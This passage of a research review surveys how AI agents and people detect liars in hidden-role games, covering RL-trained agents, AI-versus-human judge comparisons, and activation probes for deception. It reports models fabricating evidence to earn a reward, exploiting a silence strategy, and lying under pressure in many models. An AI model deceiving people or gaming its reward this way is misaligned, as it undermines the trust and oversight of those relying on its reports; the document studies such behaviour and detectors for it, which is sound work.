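The good side rarely wins by chance. If players chose teams at random and evil players always sabotaged their quests, the good side would win about 4% of games. Agents on the good side that acted at random won no games.

GRAIL's lead over ReCon is large, and the method must explain it, since both used the same language model. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is only three wins in 80 games, which could easily be chance, but GRAIL was more efficient, producing less than a tenth as much text per round. GRAIL also works better with small models. With an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, it won more often than a reasoning agent that used the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

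Identical teammates make a detector look more useful than it would be on its own. Four GRAIL agents reach similar beliefs and have enough votes to approve any team. When one GRAIL agent joined three ReCon agents against o4-mini, the good side won 25% of games, the same as without it. The good side won 65% with two GRAIL agents and 90% with three. The mixed teams in the Among Us tournament had the same problem. GRAIL might overcome this by persuading its teammates, but Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that it often fails to explain its reasoning convincingly.

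The opponents also made GRAIL's job easier, because they were instructed to sabotage quests unless they had a compelling strategic reason to hold back. An evil player who sabotages a two-person quest immediately reveals itself to a good partner. Opponents that let the early quests succeed would give GRAIL less evidence.

### Rewards for listening and speaking

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, played Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor on a small grid of rooms. After someone reported a body, each player spoke twice, in messages of up to 20 tokens, and then everyone voted.

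Winning is a poor training signal for crewmates, because one can vote correctly and still lose, or vote for the wrong player and win because the others chose better. Sarkar and colleagues added separate training signals for listening and speaking. Before the discussion and after every message, the software prompts each living crewmate for its vote and records the probability of each possible answer.

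The listening signal penalizes a crewmate according to the probability p that it gives to the real impostor:

listening loss = −ln(p)

A crewmate who gives the impostor 25% has a loss of 1.39, which falls to 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. The speaking signal rewards a crewmate for moving the whole crew's beliefs toward the truth:

speaking reward = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the real impostor. If three crewmates give the impostor 30%, 40% and 20%, B is 0.9. If a message changes these to 50%, 60% and 40%, B rises to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6. Impostors train with the opposite reward, so they gain by making the crew less certain of the truth.

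The untrained model won less than 20% of its games, and so did a larger version with 7 billion parameters. Training only on wins and finished tasks helped, but the crewmates still voted roughly at random, even when they started from a version that had already learned to identify impostors. Adding the listening signal greatly increased the win rate, and the speaking reward increased it a little more. Crews trained with both won twice as often as crews trained with neither. The impostors in this comparison had not trained against the crew. When the two sides took turns training against each other, the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

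The trained crewmates accused suspects directly and reported useful observations, such as a player leaving the room where the body was. They also made up evidence. The speaking reward depends on whether a message moves the crew toward the real impostor, so a convincing false report is rewarded as much as a true one. A judge who relied on catching false statements would therefore flag crewmates along with the impostor.

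In some runs, the crewmates learned to win without any useful discussion by staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail as soon as the impostor also kept quiet. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by including one crewmate who did not learn along with the rest. Even in the final version, crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor.

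### Newer training methods

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also found that wins are an unreliable training signal. When they rewarded a model only for winning at Werewolf, its average reward rose to 0.88 during training but fell to 0.38 by the end. Rewarding correct guesses about which side each player was on worked better. In Avalon, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from about 55% to 78% during training.

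Three other models improved less and finished at 69% to 71%. Calling every player good would score 60% in a five-player game and 67% in a six-player one, so those three probably learned only a little about who was evil. Qwen2.5-7B started below that baseline, and some of its gain may come simply from learning that most players are good.

*AVCORP* reports a stronger result from a different kind of training. It uses five-player Avalon with no special roles, in which one good player, the Investigator, tries to name both evil players. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, on written examples of the Investigator's reasoning. For each player, the examples give a case for and against the player being evil, a level of suspicion, and what the player seems to believe. For strong suspects, they also include what the player wants the Investigator to believe. On 25 games not used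 in training, the best version beat GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5.

Those games are artificial, however. A program generated the teams, votes and quest results, and other models wrote nearly all the dialogue using tactics assigned to each player. The tactics depended partly on the player's side. The most skilled evil players, for example, could use only tactics that exploit or undermine others. The trained model may have learned this generator's habits, which the larger models had no chance to do. In *AVCORP*'s test on 20 games between people, though, every trained version had a higher F1 score than untrained Qwen3-8B in every round, so at least some of what the models learned applies beyond the artificial games.

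As with ReCon, a method that makes an agent better at the game doesn't necessarily favor the detectors. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single small model learned Werewolf by playing every role against itself, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The werewolves increasingly pretended to hold roles on the villagers' side. Those that survived to the end used this pretense in about 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier.

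### How much the talk added

Clay and colleagues point out that many studies of role detection include the dialogue without checking whether it matters. Two of the 2023 studies did compare results with and without dialogue.

| Study and model | Measure | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepputtis and colleagues, GPT-4 | F1 score for evil players | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Light and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Deduction accuracy | 60.7% | 76.0% |
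| Light and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Games won by the good side | 11.1% | 22.2% |

In the human Avalon games, GPT-4 scored 0.55 when it saw only the chat, but did no better than random guessing when it saw only the teams, votes and quest results. That record of play clearly contains information GPT-4 failed to use, because GRAIL's neural network, which never sees any chat, scored about 0.61 on human games. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since they come from different sets of games. GPT-4 was also not allowed to write out its reasoning, which probably hurt its performance.

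In the games of Light and colleagues, GPT-3.5 without discussion was about as accurate as a player who calls everyone good. Discussion raised its accuracy by 15 points. But the evil players often announced which side they were on, so some of the improvement probably came from confessions. The difference in wins between games with and without discussion is based on about 30 games of each kind and could be due to chance.

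GRAIL shows most clearly how much the talk contributes, because its two sources of evidence are easy to switch off. The good side still won 75% of 40 games with the graph as the only source of evidence and the smallest language model. With the language model alone, results got much worse as the model got smaller. The full system did better than either part, so the talk helped, but the system achieved most of its performance without it.

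Rahimirad and colleagues also varied β, the weight given to the talk. As β rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs stayed between 88% and 90% with a 405-billion-parameter model, but fell from 89% to 76% with the 8-billion-parameter model. The talk mainly helped GRAIL reach confident, accurate beliefs sooner, by the third round instead of the fourth or fifth, and it made a bigger difference in matches against people. This benefit doesn't come purely from the talk, because the language model is also given past quest results and the graph's current beliefs when it evaluates the chat.

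The talk is hard to use partly because honest players often get things wrong. Rahimirad and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the good agents' messages against the game record. It found false claims in 9% of GRAIL's messages when GRAIL used the largest model and 25% when it used the smallest. It found them in 20% to 33% of the DeepSeek-R1 agents' messages.

Sarkar and colleagues don't report any games without discussion, but one of their preliminary tests comes close. They trained models only to identify the impostor, using games in which the players moved at random and the untrained model wrote the messages, which were mostly off topic. Accuracy still rose from 20% to 62%. The models can't have learned much from those messages, so most of the gain presumably came from what they saw, including murders. A model with 7 billion parameters reached only 65%. Discussion probably became more useful once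 the crewmates learned to share their observations, but then it helped mainly by passing on what honest players had seen.

Zhang and colleagues found that training helped most late in the game. In one Avalon run, it raised accuracy from 58% to 71% on the first mission and from 41% to 80% on the third, when the model had more quest results, votes and dialogue to go on. Their Werewolf results are better evidence that training can help models use what players say, because Werewolf has no quests. Training raised the F1 score for identifying wolves on the third day from 0.34 to 0.75. But votes and deaths also provide evidence by then, so the next step would be to test the trained model on the same games without the dialogue.

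## AI judges and human judges compared

Most studies so far compare AI judges with random guessing or with one another, so they can't show whether a person would have caught more liars. A full comparison needs evidence on all four pairings of judge and liar, since each can be a person or an AI.

People judging whether other people are lying are right about 54% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%, according to *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo's 2006 analysis of earlier experiments. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had language models judge human statements and got nearly the same result. Kao and colleagues used a single AI judge on both human and AI games of Mafia. The best evidence on people judging AI liars comes from *RogueAI*, a game in which visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents and tried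 to pick out the deceptive one.

| | Human liars | AI liars |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | About 54% of statements judged correctly (Bond and DePaulo); chance is 50% | Liar identified in 56.6% of sessions (*RogueAI*); chance is 50% |
| AI judges | 54.6% of statements judged correctly (Markowitz and Levine); at least one mafia player named in 58.6% of readings (Kao and colleagues), chance is 40.3% | At least one mafia player named in 52.3% of readings (Kao and colleagues); chance is 37.8% |

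There is the least evidence on people judging AI liars, all of it from one pilot study in which a single model played the liar. There is more on AI models judging AI liars. In the study by Cui and colleagues, for example, five models identified Werewolf players' sides from single remarks with 61% to 70% accuracy. But nearly every study uses a different task, which makes the results hard to compare.

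Comparing one cell with another is also misleading because the tasks differ. Picking one of two suspects, for example, is a different problem from naming at least one of two mafia among ten players. Only the two results from Kao and colleagues share a judge and a task. To compare judges fairly, researchers have to have people and machines judge the same liars.

### Judging human liars

Markowitz and Levine gave four models 700 texts from five earlier studies, including hotel reviews, court testimony, opinions about friends and denials of cheating. In half of the runs, the models could first look up passages from research on one of seven theories of deception. Over 39,200 judgments, accuracy was 54.5% with access to this research and 54.6% without it.

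The theories did change how often the models judged texts truthful. Models judged only 32.2% of the texts truthful when they consulted the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that others could check. They judged 88.1% truthful when they consulted truth-default theory, which holds that people are usually honest and usually believe one another. In the Avalon test by Clay and colleagues, reading the earlier messages also made Gemini more likely to judge messages truthful, but hardly any better at telling true messages from deceptive ones.

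Without a theory to consult, the models judged 59.7% of the texts truthful. If half of the texts were lies, the models accepted about 64% of the true ones and caught about 45% of the lies. Two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of DeepSeek V4, were fairly recent, so the low average isn't due only to old models.

Markowitz and Levine note that the two best ways to detect deception are evidence and confessions, and that tests like theirs rule out both. But hidden-role games provide evidence, such as votes and deaths, so a judge who sees a whole game should be able to do better than 54%.

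In *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* (2020), Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues had people play Mafia by text. A classifier distinguished mafia from bystanders with 70.3% accuracy, better than the human players. How good this is depends on the share of mafia in the test, because calling everyone a bystander would score 80% if two players in ten were mafia. The classifier may also have relied on habits other than lying. For example, the mafia talked more than the bystanders, apparently to win votes, even though the group tended to eliminate talkative players.

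In *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models and how to find them*, Yoo and Kim (2024) gave the same kind of task to several language models, which read records of human Mafia games and predicted who the mafia were. Kao and colleagues, who borrowed their scoring method from this study, report that a language-model detector did significantly better than chance and became more accurate as it read more of the game.

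*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) compares people and models on the same 51 Werewolf matches, which contain 484 votes. People on the village side voted for a werewolf 76.7% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. People were also more accurate at identifying which side players were on (76.1% against 68.1%), but models that had trained on other games from the same collection did better than people at this. The werewolves in these matches were probably people too. Either way, the comparison is fair in that people and models judged the same players.

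People also did better than GPT-4 at identifying the evil players in the human Avalon games that Stepputtis and colleagues collected.

### One AI judge for human and AI games

Kao and colleagues had the same AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, look for liars in games played by AIs and in games played by humans. In the AI games, all ten players were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The human games came from an existing collection whose players had signed up through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. GPT-4-Turbo read each game up to the end of the first day and named two suspects, then repeated this after each later day. The 35 AI games produced 111 readings, and the 28 human games produced 87.

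The judge named at least one mafia player in 52.3% of the AI readings and 58.6% of the human ones. After subtracting the chance baseline for each set of games, the judge's margin over guessing was

52.3 − 37.8 = 14.5 points for the AI games

58.6 − 40.3 = 18.3 points for the human games

so the gap between them shrinks from 6.3 points to 3.8. The judge named both mafia players in 8.1% of the AI readings and 12.6% of the human ones, where chance is 2.2% and 2.6%.

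The samples are too small to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models are better than people at this kind of deception. If all 198 readings were independent, the margin of error on the 6.3-point difference would be about 14 points. They aren't independent, because the same game can appear up to four times, and a judge who suspects the wrong player on the second day may well suspect the same player on the third. If each game counted only once, the margin of error would be about 25 points.

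The results for each day also vary more than the averages suggest. The last column gives the chance baseline for a ten-player game if the judge rules out everyone the mafia have killed at night.

| Record up to | AI games: at least one named | Human games: at least one named | Chance after ruling out night victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 38% |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 42% |
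| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 46% |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 52% |

On the fourth day the result reverses and the judge does better on the AI games, although the paper describes the result as consistent across days. The reversal means little on its own, since a single game would move either percentage by more than 11 points. The judge also did slightly worse than chance after one day of AI talk, though the paper describes it as consistently better than chance.

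The published baseline is too low for the later days. The mafia kill only bystanders, so a judge can clear every night victim without considering the conversation. The corrected baseline averages about 43% over all the AI readings, which reduces the judge's margin from 14.5 points to less than 10. The baseline for the human games rises by a similar amount. Some of the improvement from day to day therefore comes from deaths narrowing the list of suspects, rather than from judges reading the conversation better.

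The AI games are also much longer than the human games. An average human game had about 73 messages of six words each, or some 430 words. An average AI game had 269 messages of 110 words each, or nearly 30,000 words. Kao and colleagues argue that the length didn't overwhelm the judge, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But each extra day also adds votes and deaths, which could help the judge more than the added length hurts it. A fairer test would limit AI players to messages as short as the human ones.

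The amount of text matters for human judges too. The AI players produced more than 9,000 words in each day's two-and-a-half-minute discussion. No person could have read that much while playing, so people could judge such a game only afterwards.

Even if the difference in accuracy is real, it might not come from better lying. A judge finds the mafia by comparing them with the bystanders, so it will do badly if the bystanders look guilty. In one game, GPT-4-Turbo suspected Ronny, a bystander, partly for hinting that other players were steering the conversation. It explained another wrong guess partly by citing Elliot's accusation and vote against River, although River was mafia and mafia players rarely vote against each other. The first mistake could reflect the way GPT-4o plays a bystander, and the second looks like poor reasoning by the judge.

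The human players may not have been very good liars either. Kao and colleagues dropped 16 of the original 44 human games because players didn't vote or had technical problems, and the six-word messages in the rest suggest that many players put in little effort. Experienced players might have been much harder to catch.

GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and newer judges may do better. *SocialGym* (2026) reports how often AI villagers voted for a living werewolf in 270 games with AI players. GPT-5-mini did so 77% of the time, compared with 39% for random voting, and GPT-4o did so 76% of the time. Some small models did worse than random voting. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, scored only 16%, perhaps partly because a vote for a dead player counts as a mistake.

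The nearly identical scores of GPT-5-mini (77%) and the people in *Multi-agent KTO* (76.7%) don't show that the model judges as well as people do, because they faced different werewolves in different versions of the game. The results from *SocialGym* are also hard to compare with those of Kao and colleagues, because the villagers in *SocialGym* judged while playing, whereas Kao and colleagues used a judge outside the game.

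### People and models in the same games

Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL, their Avalon agent that combines a language model with a probability calculator, against human liars. In each game, two people played the evil side, and a third played on the good side with three AI agents. None of the people knew that any players were AI. Fifteen groups each played one game with GRAIL agents and one with agents that ran on o4-mini.

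The good side won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with o4-mini. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). With so few games, GRAIL's true win rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%.

Votes on quest teams test the judges better than wins do. GRAIL was significantly better than the human players at approving all-good teams and rejecting the others (p = 0.007), which is some evidence that it is the better judge of human liars. But the human players were novices, and GRAIL's advantage may come more from calculations based on votes and quest results than from recognizing lies.

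After each game, participants rated the good players without knowing which ones were AI. They found GRAIL's comments more helpful than those of the human good players (p = 0.035). They also rated its contribution to the team somewhat higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

GRAIL was less certain about who was evil when it played against people than against other AI agents. Rahimirad and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at deception, but Kao and colleagues concluded the opposite. GRAIL's network had learned from human games, so if anything, people should have been easier for it to read. But the AI opponents' prompts favored sabotage, which may have given them away sooner. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the prompts make direct comparison difficult.

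The win rates don't show whether people or AI opponents were better liars. Teams of four GRAIL agents won between 45% and 90% of their games against AI opponents that didn't play at random. With a person on its team, GRAIL won 67% of its games against people, which is in the middle of that range.

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, puts AI agents on the evil side of Avalon. People played in three randomly assigned conditions with different numbers of AI agents on the evil team. Evil teams with an AI agent succeeded far less often than all-human evil teams.

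The mixed teams of one person and one AI agent did especially badly. Weak lying by the AI agents can't easily explain this, because a team of two AI agents should then have done even worse. The person and the AI agent may have found it hard to coordinate, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how well people detect AI lies.

Secret Hitler is a hidden-role game in which a liberal majority faces a few fascists, one of whom is Hitler. In each round, the players elect a government that chooses a policy in secret, so a fascist who passes a harmful policy can claim there was no better option. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compared language models playing the game with rule-based programs and with records of human games. The models were therefore both the liars and the judges, and people served only as a reference.

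Bauer found that models playing as fascists failed to keep up their deception and often revealed hidden information. Their games were also about 40% shorter than human ones, but this is weak evidence of failed deception because fascists can win early too. The leaks support Bauer's conclusion more directly. Prompting the models to reason step by step or giving them a memory didn't improve their play, and lowered the fascists' win rate by up to 23.2%.

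Bauer assessed the models' judgment by measuring how often their votes matched those of expert human players. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, agreed with the experts 59.7% of the time, while rule-based programs agreed 86.7% of the time. Agreement with experts doesn't measure lie detection, because experts can be fooled too. Since the rule-based programs matched most of the expert votes, those votes probably depended more on the state of the game than on anyone's honesty.

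In 2026, Bauer and colleagues introduced ParliamentBench, a benchmark built on Bauer's framework and measures. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), which describes a system that creates games to provoke behaviors such as deception, cites ParliamentBench as an example of scoring rules that researchers designed by hand for a single hidden-role game.

On balance, these studies suggest that people were better than the models at playing a hidden enemy, although Kao and colleagues found the AI mafia slightly harder to identify. Both results could be right, because a model might write convincing messages but still lose by coordinating badly, sabotaging too early or forgetting what it is supposed to hide. Many of the models are also old, so the comparison may not hold for newer ones.

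### People judging AI liars

*RogueAI* comes closest to a direct comparison between human and machine judges of AI liars. Each player questioned two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One had permission to deceive the player about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account, and the other had to tell the truth. The player knew these rules but not which agent was which. Both agents were told that the one judged guilty would be permanently shut off, so the honest agent also had a reason to be persuasive.

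Players could ask each agent up to four questions and then had to choose which one to shut off. They chose the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed sessions (56.6%). That is better than guessing, but the margin of error is almost 5 points, so the players' true advantage could be very small.

Asking more questions didn't help, and players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Questions about specific facts, such as times or access logs, didn't help either, perhaps because both agents knew the facts of the case equally well. Players who directly accused an agent of lying were right in 50.6% of sessions, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, though the difference is small enough that it could be chance. The paper suggests that these players may have been confirming a suspicion instead of testing it, and that an accusation gives the agent a chance to deny it convincingly.

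Players did best on the email case (59.9%) and worst on one in which a villain impersonated a superhero (46.7%), although these differences could be due to chance.

The deceptive agent's style gave it away more reliably than players realized. It asked the player questions three times as often as the honest agent, and it used hedging words such as "maybe" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the honest agent. Its answers were also slightly shorter. A simple classifier that used these signs and the presence of ellipses identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of sessions. Choosing the agent that wrote less would have been right 60.8% of the time, which is close enough to the players' own score that the difference could be chance.

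The 19-point gap between the classifier and the players is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison favors the classifier. It was trained on about 330 sessions with known answers before each test on the rest, while the players had no training. All the sessions used the same three stories and the same liar model, GPT-4.1, so the classifier may have learned how that model responds to a few particular prompts. The researchers also chose the signs after examining the full set of conversations. A different model, or one instructed to avoid these signs, might be much harder to catch.

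The classifier isn't a language model either, so *RogueAI* doesn't show how well an ordinary AI judge would have done. Nobody appears to have published a test in which people and language models judge the same AI liars. Cui and colleagues came close by having three people who didn't know the speakers' roles rate 392 remarks from AI Werewolf games. On a scale from 0 to 3, wolves scored 0.42 higher than villagers for defending themselves excessively or at too much length, and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable. They also scored higher for emotional emphasis and for talking about themselves.

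People noticed differences between the two sides, but Cui and colleagues didn't ask them to guess who was a wolf. The AI judges did guess, using a different sample of remarks from the same games. Asking people the same question would let researchers compare human and AI judges. Researchers could also make this comparison by having language models read the *RogueAI* conversations, though the models would be judging answers to questions that someone else had chosen.

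Until someone runs such a test, the best clues come from the few studies in which people and some kind of machine judged the same liars.

| Liars | People | Machine judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human Avalon players (Stepputtis and colleagues) | F1 score of 0.72 | GPT-4: 0.58 |
| Werewolf players (*Multi-agent KTO*) | 76.7% of votes correct | GPT-4o-mini: 67.2% |
| Human Mafia players (Ibraheem and colleagues) | Worse than the classifier | Classifier: 70.3% |
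| GPT-4.1 agents (*RogueAI*) | 56.6% of sessions correct | Trained classifier: 75.6% |

In these studies, people did better than general-purpose language models but worse than systems built for the task. GRAIL and the models trained on expert Werewolf games fit the same pattern. Practice on the game, with correct answers to learn from, may therefore matter more than whether the judge is a person or a machine. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are several generations old, so a current general-purpose model might beat untrained people.

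### People with an AI adviser

A detector that detects deception better than people could advise them instead of replacing them. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compares people advised by an accurate lie-detection model with people advised by an inaccurate one.

| | AUROC of the model alone | AUROC of people with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
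| Inaccurate model | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People did much better with the accurate adviser than with the inaccurate one, so they paid attention to the advice. But they wrongly rejected some of the accurate adviser's confident accusations, and would have done better still by accepting everything it told them. With the inaccurate adviser, people did slightly better than the adviser alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

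A person who can overrule a good detector may therefore clear some liars that it caught. Giving a person the final say could still be right if false accusations do serious harm.

### Spotting a machine is a different task

Some similar-sounding studies test whether judges can tell a machine from a person. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) studied middle-school students playing a game called DoppelBot. Three to five students chat anonymously with an equal number of AI doubles, each imitating one student's interests and writing style. After each 100-second round, the students vote on who is an AI.

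The students got better at identifying the doubles with practice, even as the doubles became more personalized. They came to rely less on writing style and more on what they knew about one another. The doubles deceive by pretending to be real students, but a student can catch one without recognizing a particular lie, for example by asking about something only a person in the room would know.

Studies of how well adults and AI judges can tell people from AI have produced mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents talked in groups and then tried to work out which of the others were human. People were right 72.1% of the time and AI agents 46.9%. But newer models did well in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), where they read two conversations and chose the one between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 76%, compared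 with 50% for guessing.

Neither result should be used to compare how well humans and AIs detect lies. The AI agents in the Turing Hotel wrote much longer messages than people did, which could help a judge spot a machine but wouldn't show whether it was lying. In a hidden-role game played entirely by models, signs that a player is a machine don't help a judge find the deceiver, because the innocent players are machines too.

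## Reading a player's internal activations

The judges discussed so far, human or machine, had to work from what a liar said and did. A probe is a small classifier that instead uses the liar's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes each word. It can therefore detect some lies that a reader of the transcript could not tell from the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue it, so only its denials were lies. The researchers' probe told the two sets of denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

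Only the model's developer, or someone running a model with public weights, can see the activations. Some researchers have trained a probe on simple lies and tested it in a hidden-role game, while others have trained one on lies from the game and tested it elsewhere.

### How a linear probe works

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built their probes for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 40 layers. After each layer, Phi-4 represents every token (a word or part of one) as 5,120 numbers. Building the probe takes four steps:

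1. Collect texts in contrasting groups, such as answers given under an instruction to be honest and answers given under an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Run Phi-4 over each text and save the 5,120 numbers after layer 20 for the last ten tokens.
3. Find one weight for each of the 5,120 numbers, so that the weighted sum comes out high for dishonest texts and low for honest ones.
4. Fix the weights and use them to score new texts.

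If h is the list of numbers for a token, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there were only two numbers per token, with weights 1.5 and −0.8 and b = −0.2. A token with activations 1.0 and 0.5 has a sum of 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.9 and a score of 0.71. A token with activations −0.4 and 0.9 has a sum of −1.52 and a score of 0.18. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −ln(p) on dishonest examples and −ln(1 − p) on honest ones. Phi-4 itself doesn't change.

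AUROC then measures how often a deceptive statement scores higher than an honest one. If two deceptive statements score 0.71 and 0.40 and two honest ones score 0.55 and 0.18, the deceptive statement scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

### From simple prompts to Among Us

The training data for the main result was unrelated to Among Us. It was an existing set of contrasting honest and dishonest examples of the "pretend you're a dishonest model" kind. The test data was what players thought, said and did in the game. GPT-4o-mini was given each player's role and private reasoning, and rated every step of the 400 games between Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception. Few ratings fell in the middle of the scale, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso checked some by hand and were satisfied with them as yes-or-no labels.

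The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. The Werewolf players' suspicion scores in WOLF were barely better than guessing. The comparison favors the probe, because those players were judged against noisier labels and couldn't see anyone's private reasoning, but the gap is still very large.

Two other sets of training examples worked well in the game. One paired questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers. The other added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest to the same questions and answers.

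Probes trained on the other data could not tell correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers when the model wasn't instructed to pretend. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that Phi-4 wasn't trying to deceive anyone there. When they gave it the beginning of a wrong answer, it often completed the answer truthfully. For example, after "If you cross your eyes for too long, they will get", it wrote that they get tired and sore.

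If they are right, the probes detect an intention to deceive and ignore mere falsehood, as a good lie detector should. But a probe that detected only whether the model had been assigned a dishonest role would fail on TruthfulQA in the same way.

### The impostor or the lie

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso themselves acknowledge that their methods might work for "uninteresting reasons", such as recognizing tokens associated with impostors or crewmates. They also note that their deception label is strongly correlated with being an impostor, because crewmates almost never lie.

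A rough calculation shows how far role alone could go. Suppose two impostors and five crewmates each take the same number of steps, crewmates never deceive, and impostors lie in 60% of their steps. For every seven steps, one from each player, there are then 1.2 lies and 5.8 honest steps on average, and 0.8 of the honest steps come from impostors. A detector that flagged every impostor and no crewmate would catch every lie and wrongly flag 0.8/5.8 = 14% of the honest steps. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

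1 − 0.14/2 = 0.93

If GPT-4o-mini rated 90% of the impostors' steps as deceptive in the broader sense, the same detector would score 0.98 for deception. The 60% and 90% are made up but plausible, and they produce almost the same pair of scores as the real probe, with a higher score for deception than for lying.

They reply that they kept the prompts as simple as possible, with only the rules of the game, and published the probe's score for every token so readers can see what it responds to. In their examples, the scores for an impostor and a crewmate are similar at first and diverge as the model moves on to its reasoning and action. They also report AUROCs above 0.95 when the probe is run on a player's deceptive statement without the reasoning that led to it.

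This helps only a little. Even the simplest prompt has to tell the impostor that it is one, and the sample prompt also lists the names of all the impostors. A model that plays the role well will represent that fact internally whenever it plans or speaks, whether or not it is lying at that moment. The token scores also show that the probe responds to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion", which suggests that it partly tracks vocabulary.

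Another of their experiments makes the score harder to interpret. When they trained probes on small samples of the same data, the probes had quite different weights but performed equally well. A probe can use 5,120 numbers to separate two groups of texts in many ways, so a high AUROC doesn't show which difference between the groups it has found.

Comparing impostors' lies with impostors' honest statements, and leaving out the crewmates, would test whether a detector picks up lying or only the player's role. A detector that picks up only roles would score 0.5 on that comparison. The published scores of 0.94 and 0.99 pool both roles, so they don't show which one the detector picks up.

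### Features that should mean deception

A probe needs labeled examples of honesty and dishonesty. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalizes active features, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one token. A dictionary may have 65,000 features, too many to inspect by hand, so another language model usually labels each one after reading the texts that activate it most. If one feature meant "I am lying", it would work as a lie detector and might also provide a way to stop the model from lying.

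Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose ten features that differed most between honest and dishonest answers outside the game, then measured how well each one separated impostors from crewmates.

| Automatic label of the feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
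| Misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining that it can't deceive | 0.526 |
| Four other features about honesty, humility or giving information | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The four features that scored exactly 0.500 probably never became active in the game. The score of 0.182 is far enough below 0.5 to be informative, since reversing that feature's predictions would give 0.818, the third-best score in the table. Anyone who trusted the feature's label would have tended to accuse the wrong side. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to players who are analyzing deception, which is mostly what crewmates do.

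These scores are the clearest case of the role problem, because the test was to tell impostors from crewmates, regardless of whether anyone was lying.

Next, they tried to make Llama 3.3 70B more honest as an impostor by steering several features, which means artificially raising or lowering them while the model writes. Small changes had no effect, and large ones made the model ramble. One steered impostor wrote "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY". A feature can therefore correlate with the impostor role without controlling whether the model lies.

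### A failure in a game based on Secret Hitler

The features did worse in another game. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted Secret Hitler, the game of liberals and hidden fascists that Bauer also used. The model gets a fake record of the first rounds and makes a single decision, rather than playing the whole game. It is the secret Fascist leader, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Lying is against the rules of the game, but the incoming president can pardon it. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and possibly win.

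All 38 models tested lied at least once, but the number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model, and a model that lied once in 30 trials would count the same as one that always lied. Models also lied when the sides had harmless names, such as Snails and Slugs.

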